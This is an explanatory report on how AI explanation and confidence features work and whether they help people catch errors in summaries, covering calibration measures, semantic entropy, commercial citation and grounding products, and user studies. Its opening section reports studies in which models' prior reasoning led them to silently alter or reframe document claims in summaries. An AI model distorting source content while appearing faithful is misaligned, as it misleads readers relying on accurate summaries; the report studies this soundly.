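Researchers can also test whether the written steps matter by changing them. According to Young, Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes and found that the effect on the answer varied widely between tasks. A developer could use AT2, the attention method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, to check whether a sentence about two approved repairs affected the summary.

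### Reasoning that changes a summary

A summary can be less accurate when the model reasons before writing it. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) built 940 pairs of documents that read like reports of large studies. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim. One claim agreed with what models had learned, and the other conflicted with it. Many of the conflicting claims were health misinformation or social stereotypes. The researchers counted a summary as accurate if it reported the claim as written, with or without a separate disclaimer.

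When the claim conflicted, Llama-3.1-70B's summaries were accurate in 69.6 per cent of cases without prior reasoning and 54.3 per cent with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy fell from 66.7 to 10.3 per cent, largely because the model often presented the document as a parody or thought experiment. A reader would notice that, as well as a refusal, which also counted as a failure. GPT-4o's failures were harder to spot because its reasoning typically discussed structure and style and never mentioned that the summary would alter the claim.

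The models rarely altered claims about which they had no firm prior belief, and training does not teach them to treat bridge repairs as a suspect topic. The problem is more likely to affect a council report that contains a false claim about, for example, vaccines. A press officer might want the summary to reproduce that claim so that someone could correct it.

### Probabilities shown as highlights

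The simplest display of confidence colours words to which the model gave a low probability. In the invented figures for the council, "two" had a probability of 0.3, so a program that colours everything below 0.4 would mark it. That would be a useful warning, but the program would also mark words whose probability was low only because the model could have used a similar word, such as "work" instead of "repair". It would not mark "bridges", which was almost certain once the model had written "two".

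Averaging the probabilities over a whole statement avoids scattered colours but can hide one doubtful word among many likely ones. The display also requires the provider to make the probabilities available.

### A stated percentage

A user can instead ask the model how sure it is, but the figure it gives is also generated text. The position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models have learned how people express confidence, but not how often people are right when they express it.

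Stated confidence is calibrated if it matches the actual frequency of correct answers, so that 80 per cent of the statements given 80 per cent confidence are right. There are two common measures, both of which *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts *N* statements into groups *b* by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size *n<sub>b</sub>* of each group. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence *c<sub>j</sub>* in each statement and the outcome *z<sub>j</sub>*, which is 1 if the statement is right and 0 if it is wrong:

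$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr| \qquad\qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(c_j - z_j)^2$$

Lower is better for both. The council summary is much too short for a real measurement, but it shows how they differ:

| Stated confidence in the bridges, the cost and the traffic (%) | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 90, 90 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 67, 67, 67 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
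| 10, 90, 90 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Two of the three statements are right, so a model that gives each one 67 per cent has no calibration error, but its identical percentages don't help the reader decide which statement to check. The figures in the last row identify the wrong statement but have a worse ECE. A low calibration error, which a provider may advertise, therefore doesn't show that the model's percentages help anyone find mistakes.

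Models are still poor at stating how confident they are. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) used Brier scores to compare the stated confidence of 15 frontier models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing. Small models are even worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, and a measure computed from token probabilities separates their right and wrong answers much better than their stated confidence does.

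A model may contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence suggests. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal states, almost unrelated to the signal behind the percentage they stated. Adjusting the internal states to bring the percentage into line with the accuracy signal substantially reduced the calibration error. Users cannot do this with a better prompt, because it requires access to the model's internals.

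A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis, measures how often models do so when they should, using 6,000 questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). When the test launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The questions came with no source because they test knowledge stored in the model. The results therefore show how readily a model guesses from memory, but a model that rarely guesses could still misread a report it is given.

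### Agreement across samples

Running the model several times gives a measure of confidence that depends on neither its choice of words nor its stated percentage. If the facts change from run to run, the model is probably guessing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a score in three steps:

1. Generate several answers to the same question. They used ten.
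2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model decides.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread over different meanings.

With *P*(*c*) as the probability of meaning *c*, the semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_c P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

The full method calculates *P*(*c*) from token probabilities. A simpler version just counts the answers in each group, works about as well, and needs only the text. Suppose ten answers about the council's decision include seven that mention one bridge and three that mention two:

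$$SE = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.3\ln 0.3) \approx 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning would score 0, and an even split between two meanings would score 0.69. The score would also be 0.61 if seven answers mentioned two bridges and three mentioned one, so the score shows that the number of bridges needs checking but not which number is right.

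Repeated summaries may differ because they select different facts. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues therefore split the text into single facts, had a model write questions that each fact would answer, and compared new answers to each question. For the council summary, one such question would be "How many bridges will the council repair?" Grouping answers by meaning can also fail. In one case, the program treated "1 October 1998" and "1998" as different meanings, which made a consistent model look uncertain.

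Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers withheld the source passages even where the datasets provided them, because models that could read the passages made too few errors to study. The result is therefore good evidence about answers from memory but little evidence about summaries.

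### Errors the model repeats

The samples can split seven to three only if the model gives substantial probability to more than one answer. Another model might give "two" a probability of 0.99 because it makes the same error on sentence 4 every time. All ten answers would then mention two bridges, the semantic entropy would be 0, and the word "two" would have no highlight. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not address systematic errors of this kind.

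Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. On trivia and science questions, four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters gave these results:

| Method | AUROC for errors that vary | AUROC for errors the model repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
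| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail here because the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed. The weak results for the other two methods are more informative because the selection did not guarantee them. In larger models, errors that varied across samples became much rarer, while errors that repeated stayed about as common or increased slightly, so checking for agreement misses a growing share of the remaining errors.

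A second model can help detect self-consistent errors, just as it can help judge a summary. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues had a second model process each answer and trained a small classifier on that model's internal states. Combining this classifier with a similar one for the original model improved detection of self-consistent errors in every test. An ordinary user cannot build such a classifier, but could ask a second assistant how many bridges the council will repair and, if the answers differ, read sentences 1 and 4.

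## Explanation features in commercial products

Most commercial explanation features are citations. An early exception was Explain, a function that the German company Aleph Alpha added to its language models in 2023. Explain showed which parts of the input had influenced an output, and the company presented it as the main advantage of its models over those of larger competitors.

### What Aleph Alpha promised

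On 13 April 2023, Aleph Alpha (2023) announced an extension to its Luminous models. The company promised that the extension would show which passages in a source had caused or contradicted an answer, and would let customers withhold answers that had no matching trustworthy source. Luminous accepted images as well as text, so the function covered both. The company aimed the extension at law, healthcare and banking, and advertised the "successful prevention of hallucinations".

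Explain was based on AtMan, which reduces the attention to one part of the input and measures how much less likely the output becomes. This measures how much that part influences the output, but contradiction and trustworthy sourcing depend on whether the input supports the output. In the company's example, the word "French" made the completion "pizza" less likely without contradicting it. If Explain used such negative scores to find contradictions, as its basis in AtMan suggests, some of the contradictions it found would have been false. Withholding answers that the source barely influenced would not have stopped the statement about two bridges, for the reason described earlier.

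The launch attracted a lot of attention. The Decoder's *German AI startup cracks chatbot black box* said OpenAI would probably have to adopt similar technology to stay in the European market. Aleph Alpha then included Explain in all its Control models, versions of Luminous trained to follow instructions. According to The Decoder, users saw probabilities and the words in the prompt that had mattered most. Hahn's *Control AI* reported that Jonas Andrulis, the company's founder, called the Control models "the only option on the market" for explainable and reproducible results. Aleph Alpha's customers included a German federal ministry, the city of Heidelberg and an innovation unit of the armed forces. Andrulis also said the new models answered more accurately, but the company had no benchmarks to support this.

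Developers could build Explain into their own programs. *Explanation*, a page of Aleph Alpha's developer documentation, describes a service that returns how much each section of a prompt affected each token of the output. According to a copy of the documentation hosted by Tessl, the service's settings let developers score the prompt by token, word, sentence or paragraph, and explain either the whole output or single tokens. For the council summary, it would be sensible to score sentences against a whole statement.

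Another setting squared the scores or took their absolute values. Both remove the minus sign, so "French" would have looked like the main reason for "pizza" when it was the main reason against it. A lay reader could not have known this from the heat map.

Aleph Alpha gives an image example similar to the fictional photograph. The model receives a picture of a guitar with a text prompt, and the highest scores go to the word "instrument" in the prompt and the part of the picture showing the guitar's head. From these scores, a user can see that the model used the picture.

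### The sale to Cohere

Aleph Alpha announced an investment of more than $500 million in late 2023, but by September 2024 it was leaving the race to build the most powerful models, according to Bergen (2024). Its new main product was PhariaAI, a platform on which companies and public authorities run AI applications. The European Open Source AI Index quotes Andrulis as saying, "Just having an European LLM is not sufficient as a business model." It also notes that the model details for Luminous are now marked as deprecated, a label for software that a company no longer recommends and usually plans to remove.

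Aleph Alpha advertised PhariaAI's explainability too, and the platform's documentation still describes the AtMan-based Explain function. But PhariaAI was also meant to work with other companies' models. The August 2025 release notes, *PhariaAI v1.250800.0*, describe how customers can forward requests to outside models when their own hardware is too small. Explain presumably could not cover those requests, because AtMan has to change attention scores inside the model and outside providers' interfaces do not normally allow that.

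Andrulis had to step down as chief executive by October 2025, and the company cut about 50 jobs in early 2026, The Decoder reports. On 16 September 2026, Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses and governments, announced a signed merger agreement with Aleph Alpha, subject to regulatory approval. Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert groß in KI-Start-up Cohere* (2026) describes the merger as effectively a takeover, and lists explainability among the Aleph Alpha strengths that the merger was meant to combine with Cohere's global reach. The deal appears to have closed by 13 November, when Cohere listed Aleph Alpha among its four completed acquisitions that year.

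Explain's future is less clear. Aleph Alpha's *SDK Reference*, which documents its tools for programmers, listed an "explain" command in June 2026. But in the same month, Aleph Alpha's *PhariaAI v1.260600.0* deprecated the "luminous worker", a component for running models, and updated another component based on the open-source program vLLM. If Explain depends on the luminous worker, it will disappear along with that component unless someone adapts it. In November, Cohere's website listed neither PhariaAI nor a separate explanation product among its main products.

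Aleph Alpha has continued its research. According to the news report *Aleph Alpha* (2026), it released Kolibri, a new language model for public administration and industry. It has also published a new approach to preventing hallucinations in systems that answer from retrieved documents (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*).

### Assistants and search engines

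Perplexity launched in December 2022 with numbered links to web pages in its answers, as did Microsoft's Bing Chat, later renamed Copilot, in February 2023. OpenAI added web search with source links to ChatGPT in October 2024, along with a button that opens a list of the sources. Anthropic added web search with citations to Claude in March 2025.

These links usually lead to a whole page, where the reader still has to find the relevant passage. If the council's report were on its website, a link after "repairs to two bridges" would open the report at the top. Finding the passage would be tedious if the report were forty pages long rather than four sentences.

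Research modes, which search for several minutes and then write a report, also show some of their steps. When OpenAI introduced deep research in ChatGPT in February 2025, a side panel listed the searches and the pages visited. Such a list narrows down the possible sources of a statement, because a page the system never opened cannot have been in its context. It does not show which of the opened pages influenced a particular sentence.

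In September 2023, Google added a double-check function to Bard, now called Gemini. When the user presses a button after reading an answer, the system searches the web for content related to each statement in the answer. It highlights a statement in green if it finds similar content, and in orange if it finds differing content or nothing relevant. It does not highlight statements it has not assessed.

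The double-check function only looks for corroboration, and Google told users that a linked page was not necessarily one the model had used for its answer. Orange is hard to interpret because it can mean either that the search found a contradiction or that it failed. The function is also unsuitable for private documents. If the council's report were not online, "The work will cost 2.4 million euros" could turn orange although it is correct, and a newspaper article about the plans for a second bridge might turn the false statement green.

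### Tools for documents

Google's NotebookLM answers questions about files the user has uploaded. Each answer contains numbered references, and clicking one opens the source at the relevant passage. In early 2024, Adobe added an assistant to its PDF reader, Acrobat. Its answers contain similar references, which link to the corresponding parts of the PDF.

This saves the user from searching a long page, and the user already knows which document the answer is supposed to come from. But for the council summary, either tool could open the document at sentence 1 and highlight "The council approved the bridge repair". The user would see text that seems to confirm the summary, but the postponed vote is mentioned three sentences below the highlight.

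In June 2024, Google announced that NotebookLM could also cite images, such as a chart on a slide. Each citation links to the whole image, so the user can see which chart an answer is based on but not which bar or label.

### Services for developers

Many products use citation functions provided by the company that supplies the model. Cohere and Anthropic both offer these functions, and Anthropic introduced its own in January 2025. Cohere lets developers choose whether the model adds citations while writing or afterwards. Sacra's *Cohere*, a profile for investors, describes an earlier Cohere assistant, Coral, that cited a company's internal data.

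Google, Microsoft and Amazon also sell checkers, which compare a finished answer with its source:

- Google's check grounding service takes an answer and a set of texts. It returns a score between 0 and 1, which roughly reflects the share of claims that the texts support, and citations for the supported claims. A claim counts only if the texts support all of it. The council summary should therefore score about 0.67, provided the checker notices the error.
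- Microsoft's groundedness detection, released as a preview in March 2024, marks unsupported passages. A later addition can rewrite them, for example by changing "two bridges" to "the bridge".
- Amazon's contextual grounding check, from July 2024, scores the whole answer and blocks it if the score is below a threshold that the developer sets.

Aleph Alpha promised to withhold answers that had no trustworthy source. Amazon's check does roughly the same, but it compares texts instead of measuring influence. Blocking is imprecise for summaries because it removes correct details along with wrong ones. If the council summary fell below the threshold, the user would lose the correct cost as well as the incorrect number of bridges.

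Another drawback of automatic correction is that when a correction is wrong, the user sees a fluent sentence with no sign that a checker flagged it, unless the developer displays the change. Developers generally decide what these services show the reader, and a checker that works in the background is not in itself an explanation feature.

Developers can also still buy influence scores. Geodesia's *Explainability API* describes one service that uses a model's internal values and another that treats the model as a black box. Developers can exclude the provider's standing instructions from the scores.

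### Clinical notes and legal research

Abridge records conversations between doctors and patients and drafts the clinical note. A doctor who selects part of the draft can see the matching part of the transcript and play the recording. The software can transcribe a word incorrectly, or transcribe the conversation correctly but summarise it incorrectly in the note. The doctor can catch the second kind of mistake by reading the transcript, but needs the recording to catch the first.

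Unlike most readers of a council summary, the doctor was also present at the conversation and may remember what the patient said. But the links start from the text of the note, so if the patient mentioned an allergy and the draft left it out, the note has no text about the allergy for the doctor to select.

Legal research tools such as Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, both launched in late 2023, link their answers to court decisions and statutes in the publishers' databases. They combine these links with an older service, the citator, which warns lawyers if a later court has overruled or criticised a decision. The warnings matter because a decision can fully support a statement about the law but no longer apply. Few other products give similar warnings. For example, if a council reversed a decision in June, an ordinary citation to a report from May would not show the change.

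### Image description

Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video, added an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. The user takes a photograph, receives a description and can ask further questions. Asking "Where is the dog?" may expose the error in the fictional description, but the model may instead invent a place for the dog. Calling a volunteer is a more reliable check, because the volunteer looks at the scene without relying on the model.

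Microsoft's Seeing AI offers a rare example of visual grounding for blind users. Since 2019, they have been able to move a finger across a photograph on the screen and hear which object is under it. Someone exploring the fictional photograph this way could find the man, the guitar and the chair, and would notice that the app never announced a dog. Comparing these objects with the description is useful only if different programs produce them, because a single program might make the same mistake in both.

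OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, could crop, enlarge and rotate an image while reasoning about it. Google's Gemini models can return the coordinates of a box around an object on a scale from 0 to 1,000, but the developer's software has to draw the box. General-purpose assistants typically describe images in plain text, without a box for each object.

### A model built to be traced

In February 2026, the start-up Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters that it presents as interpretable by design. According to the company, users can trace every token to parts of the prompt, to concepts that people can understand, and to training data.

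Before it predicts a token, the model represents what it has processed as a mixture of concepts, plus a remainder for whatever the concepts do not capture. About 33,000 of the concepts have labels from the training process, and the model learned about 100,000 more on its own. The score of each possible next token is the sum of the contributions from the concepts and the remainder. Software can therefore read each concept's contribution directly, whereas AtMan has to run an ordinary model repeatedly to estimate an influence.

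The contributions are exact, but their meaning depends on whether each concept's label accurately describes what the concept does in the model. For the word "two" in the council summary, the largest contribution might come from a concept labelled "quantities". This explanation would be faithful but wouldn't help the press officer. The trace to the prompt would be more useful to her if it led to sentence 4. Neither trace shows whether the report supports the statement.

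### What the products link

The table covers the main products described above. The last column refers to the questions introduced at the start: what caused the output, whether a source supports it, and how confident the model is.

| Product or function | Introduced | What it links or scores | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleph Alpha's Explain | 2023; Luminous models now deprecated | Output to words or passages in the prompt and parts of an image | Cause; confidence in part, through probabilities |
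| Perplexity | 2022 | Statements to web pages | Support |
| Bing Chat, now Copilot | 2023 | Statements to web pages | Support |
| ChatGPT search | 2024 | Statements to web pages | Support |
| Claude web search | 2025 | Statements to web pages | Support |
| Double-check in Bard, now Gemini | 2023 | Statements to web pages found afterwards | Support |
| NotebookLM | 2023 | Answers to passages in uploaded files | Support |
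| Acrobat's assistant | 2024 | Answers to places in a PDF | Support |
| Anthropic's citation function | 2025 | Statements to exact positions in a document | Support |
| Microsoft's groundedness detection | 2024 | Passages of an answer to a source | Support |
| Amazon's contextual grounding check | 2024 | A whole answer to a source | Support |
| Abridge | By 2023 | Parts of a note to transcript and audio | Support |
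| Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research | 2023 | Statements to cases and statutes | Support, and whether the source is still valid |
| Seeing AI's exploration by touch | 2019 | Positions in a photograph to names of objects | Support |
| Steerling-8B | 2026 | Tokens to prompt, concepts and training data | Cause |

Almost all of these features address whether the source supports the output. The scores from Amazon's and Google's checkers come from a separate program and do not measure the original model's confidence, although they can look as if they do. Explain's probabilities came closer to measuring it, but they were probabilities of wording and had the weaknesses described earlier.

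### Features that companies cut back

Other companies have also reduced what users can see, as happened with Luminous. Anthropic showed the full written reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but with the Claude 4 models, released three months later, it generally showed a summary written by a model. In May 2025, Google also replaced the raw reasoning that developers could read in its AI Studio with summaries. OpenAI had shown only summaries since its first reasoning model in September 2024, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

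A competitor can use full reasoning texts to train its own model, so a provider has a commercial interest in hiding them. Showing users a summary instead adds another step at which information can be lost. If the reasoning wrongly described sentence 4 as being about a second repair, the summary might shorten this to "reviewing the council's decisions", which omits the mistake. Citations don't create this conflict because they reveal the source, not how the model works.

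### Why citations spread and influence maps did not

Companies rarely make their product decisions public, so the reasons for this must largely be inferred. Three explanations seem plausible, some more than others.

Heavy computation was probably one reason commercial products lacked influence maps in 2023, since AtMan needs many additional runs of the model, while a citation written by the model takes only a few more tokens. But AT2 removed most of that extra computation in 2025, so it is a weak explanation for why products still lack these maps.

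The explanation features a company can offer depend largely on its access to the model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can run any method on their own models, but a legal publisher or an app such as Be My Eyes that rents a model from one of them cannot change its attention scores. ContextCite needs only the probability of a given text, but even this can be unavailable. OpenAI's chat interface, for example, has offered log-probabilities only for tokens that the model generates, not for text that the customer supplies. Aleph Alpha's tools were unusual in providing what ContextCite requires. The *SDK Reference* lists a command that returns the log-probability of each token in a text chosen by the developer. Citations need no such access, so a company can keep its citation feature when it switches to another supplier's model.

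A lack of access to the models cannot be the only reason that products lack influence maps, because the companies that own the leading models have not put such maps in their main assistants either. Sacra estimates that about 85 per cent of Cohere's revenue comes from private deployments, in which customers run the models on infrastructure they control. If Cohere drops Explain from those deployments, a lack of access to the models will not be the reason.

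The most convincing explanation for why companies offer citations rather than influence maps is that lay readers find citations easier to use. Readers know footnotes, and a citation leads them to a text they can judge for themselves. To use an influence map, they have to understand that a sentence's score doesn't show that the sentence is true or that it supports the summary. Companies also risk less embarrassment with imperfect citations than with imperfect maps. A poor map may visibly highlight commas or an empty corner of a photograph, whereas readers have to open a poor citation to notice the problem.

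Citations also help companies in ways mostly unrelated to explanation. Their links send some readers to publishers, whose content AI companies want to use and sometimes license. Citations resemble ordinary search results, which makes them a natural choice for Google and Microsoft.

Aleph Alpha's decline is weak evidence that customers did not want influence maps. The company was also trying to finance large models while competing with much richer companies, and Andrulis blamed the economics of building a European model, not a lack of interest in explanations. Customers may have valued Explain but still preferred a more capable model without it.

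## Whether explanations help people catch errors

Most explanation features in commercial products link a statement to its source. The link helps readers catch an error only if they follow it and notice that the source does not support the statement.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a person's decisions only as far as it lets them verify the system's answer with less effort than doing the task. Its main example is a program that reports that a maze has a solution. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze or trust the program. If the program draws the path, the person can check it in seconds. However, a drawn path that crosses a wall does not prove that the maze has no solution. To check which of three exits is nearest, the person would need to see the shortest path to each.

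Citations have a similar limit. If the cited passage does not support "repairs to two bridges", another part of the report still might, so the reader has to check the rest. How much time an explanation can save also depends on the length of the source, since reading the council's four sentences takes about as long as reading an explanation of them.

Fok and Weld compared 29 experiments in which people made decisions with advice from an AI system. They looked for complementary performance, meaning that the person and the system together do better than either alone. People given explanations achieved this in the five experiments where, in Fok and Weld's judgement, the explanations let them verify the answer. They did not achieve it in 21 others, including two that used heat maps to explain how a model had classified an image. In the remaining three, people achieved it with explanations, but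 also when they saw only the system's recommendation and its confidence.

The results were already public when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, which makes the pattern somewhat less convincing. Many of the failures also involved predictions that nobody could check at the time, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. Explanations should help more with summaries, because readers can check a summary against its source.

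### Trust, use and reliance

Studies of explanation features may measure trust, use or reliance. Trust is how people say they feel about a system, usually on a scale from 1 to 7 or 1 to 10. Use is what they do with a feature, such as clicking a link. Reliance is whether they accept the system's output. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) similarly groups user studies by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance. Several of those studies measured only reliance.

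A reader who rejects every summary will never accept an error, but will also get nothing from the correct summaries. Researchers therefore look for appropriate reliance, which usually means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones.

Fok and Weld object that this definition depends on luck. If a person is right 60 per cent of the time and a system 99.999 per cent, accepting the system's answer is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. They would call it appropriate to rely on the system whenever it is likely to do better than the person. Their objection matters less for summaries, because a reader can open the source to see whether a summary is right, but it is a fair defence of people who don't check every sentence from a very accurate model.

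Even people who always know when to rely on a system won't necessarily get good results. Fok and Weld imagine two people who can always tell whether a system is right, which it is only 10 per cent of the time, and who do the rest of the work themselves. If one is right 80 per cent of the time alone and the other 50 per cent, their final scores are 82 and 55 per cent.

### How often people open the source

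In everyday use, people rarely follow the links. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in about 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of those visits, compared with 15 per cent of visits to result pages without a summary. Many searches are too trivial to need checking, but the low rate of clicks on summary links contrasts sharply with the survey by Kelley and colleagues, in which 75 per cent reported checking AI output at least sometimes.

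People click sources more often in experiments, partly because they know that researchers are watching. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first observed 16 people who described their thoughts aloud, and recorded a source-clicking rate of 64 per cent. The rate was 26 per cent among 308 people who later worked alone online, and 189 of them never clicked a source.

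In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students use nine chatbots and judge whether the answers were accurate. The students clicked few references, even though their task was to check the answers, and mostly rated their satisfaction with the chatbots above 4 out of 5.

People were much more willing to open evidence on the same page. In an experiment reported in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people saw an AI system's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites and could click to reveal two passages behind each verdict. According to Sun, 64 per cent opened both passages for every claim, and only three people opened none. In a trial run, some participants had concentrated so much on the evidence that they ignored the verdict, so the researchers added a time limit and asked people whether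 to use the verdict instead of whether the claim was true.

| Study | People | What they had to do | How often they did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 900 | Click a link in an AI summary | About 1% of visits |
| Ouyang and Narechania | 12 | Click a reference in a chatbot's answer | About 12% for ChatGPT, the highest of nine |
| Kim and colleagues | 308 | Click a link below an answer | 26% of answers with links |
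| Warren and colleagues | 208 | Reveal a passage on the same page | 64% of people opened everything |

The tasks and measures differ, so the table does not show how much of the gap comes from placing evidence on the page. Warren and colleagues also found that people used the evidence less often when the system gave a written explanation.

Citations can raise trust even if nobody opens them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to web pages relevant to the answer, while others got random pages from other people's questions. Answers with citations got higher ratings, but five citations raised ratings no more than one did. Random citations also raised ratings,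 though less than relevant ones.

People checked citations for 193 of 1,976 answers, just under 10 per cent. They had less trust in the answers they checked, but they may have checked answers they already doubted, so this does not show that checking reduced their trust. The experiment did not measure whether anyone spotted a wrong answer. Three of the eight authors worked at the consulting firm Deloitte, which did not make the chatbot.

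### Links that made checking quicker

The strongest evidence that a feature helps people catch errors in summaries comes from a small study, *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024). Its interface shows the summary and the source side by side, and hovering over a phrase in the summary highlights the matching passage in the source. Twenty people, most of them from a hospital network's patient and family council, answered questions about medical notes. GPT-4 wrote the summaries, which contained real hallucinations.

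People answered 70 per cent of these questions correctly with the links, compared with 12.5 per cent without them. They were also faster with the links, taking 1.8 minutes on average instead of 2.9. Their confidence was about the same either way, so people without links apparently did not realise how often they were wrong.

The effect is large, but each percentage comes from only 40 answers. The questions were also about the hallucinated details, so people knew where to look. Someone reading the council summary would not have that help. On summaries that experts had already corrected, 75 per cent of answers were correct without the links and 90 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. A language model generated the links, and clinicians who reviewed 159 of them found 129 completely correct.

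SymGen, which links values in a text to cells in a table, helped people check text faster but not more accurately. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues gave 60 people four basketball reports each, two of them with links. Some reports contained a wrong number, taken from another cell and within two of the correct value. With links, people decided 20 per cent faster whether a report had an error, but were no better at finding errors. They were 5 per cent more confident and found the task 14 per cent easier.

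These results do not contradict Fok and Weld, who count a decision that takes less effort as an improvement. They may differ from those in *Traceable Text* because people had to search a whole report for an error that might not exist. MIT EECS says SymGen may also help readers by letting them concentrate on the parts without links. The study did not test this, because all the planted errors were in linked numbers. Readers who concentrated on the unlinked parts might have missed them.

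*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of support for checking AI output. The researchers recruited 162 people to check 15 facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30 per cent of the facts were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs most similar to the AI's answer, and the third saw an explanation written by a language model.

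| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers judged correctly (%) | 85.7 | 83.1 | 80.8 |
| Answers accepted (%) | 71.5 | 64.7 | 86.5 |
| Wrong answers caught (%), calculated | 74 | 81 | 40 |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The share of wrong answers caught follows from the two rows above it. If *w* is that share, and exactly 30 per cent of the answers were wrong, then

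$$\text{judged correctly} - \text{accepted} = 0.3w - 0.3(1-w) = 0.3\,(2w-1).$$

People shown the three paragraphs took over a quarter less time than those shown the whole article, and caught at least as many errors. But they also rejected more correct answers, about 16 per cent compared with 9. This is the same problem as with the maze, since a reader who finds no support in three paragraphs cannot know whether it is elsewhere in the article. The group with the whole article scored highest on answers that combined several parts of it.

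### Explanations that are convincing but wrong

People given the written explanation were fastest but caught only about 40 per cent of the wrong answers. The explanation raised their trust in the system that had produced the answers, though they trusted the explanation itself no more than the other groups trusted the article or paragraphs.

This part of the experiment put explanations at an unusual disadvantage. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had prompted that model to justify the answer even when it was wrong. Its responses sometimes contradicted the answer anyway. A model that actually checked the answers would probably have misled fewer people.

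Two other experiments found a similar pattern with different designs. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people judged 20 claims each, and 16 people received each kind of support. The claims came from a game where players write statements to fool others, and GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations. In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, each person answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant that was right half the time. ChatGPT wrote the assistant's explanations, which gave supporting details for the right or the wrong answer.

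| Study | What people saw | Their accuracy when the AI was right (%) | Their accuracy when the AI was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Claim only | 61 | 49 |
| | Passages from Wikipedia | 79 | 54 |
| | Explanation with a verdict | 87 | 35 |
| | Passages and explanation | 87 | 43 |
| | Arguments for both sides | 73 | 56 |
| Kim and colleagues | Answer only | 67 | 22 |
| | Answer and explanation | 78 | 17 |
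| | Answer and links | 73 | 32 |
| | Answer, explanation and links | 80 | 23 |

In both studies, explanations helped when the model was right and did harm when it was wrong. Si and colleagues found that people took about a minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half minutes with the passages, but were about equally accurate, at 74 per cent with explanations and 73 per cent with passages. GPT-3.5's verdicts were right for 78 per cent of the claims, so people who read its explanations did slightly worse than if they had accepted every verdict, and there was no complementary performance.

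Links did better in the study by Kim and colleagues. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened a link were usually wrong too, but they gave the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who did not open one. Some of this difference may be because people who choose to click are more careful in other ways. The linked pages were also real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of deployed systems.

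The best design depends on how often the system is right. In the experiment it was right 50 per cent of the time, and links alone gave the highest overall accuracy, 53 per cent. If people reacted in the same way to a system that was right 90 per cent of the time, links with an explanation would give the highest accuracy, 74 per cent. But accepting every output would give 90 per cent, so the average reader would be more accurate without checking. Average accuracy does not reflect how serious an error is, however, and the reason for checking a medical note or a council summary is to find the rare serious one.

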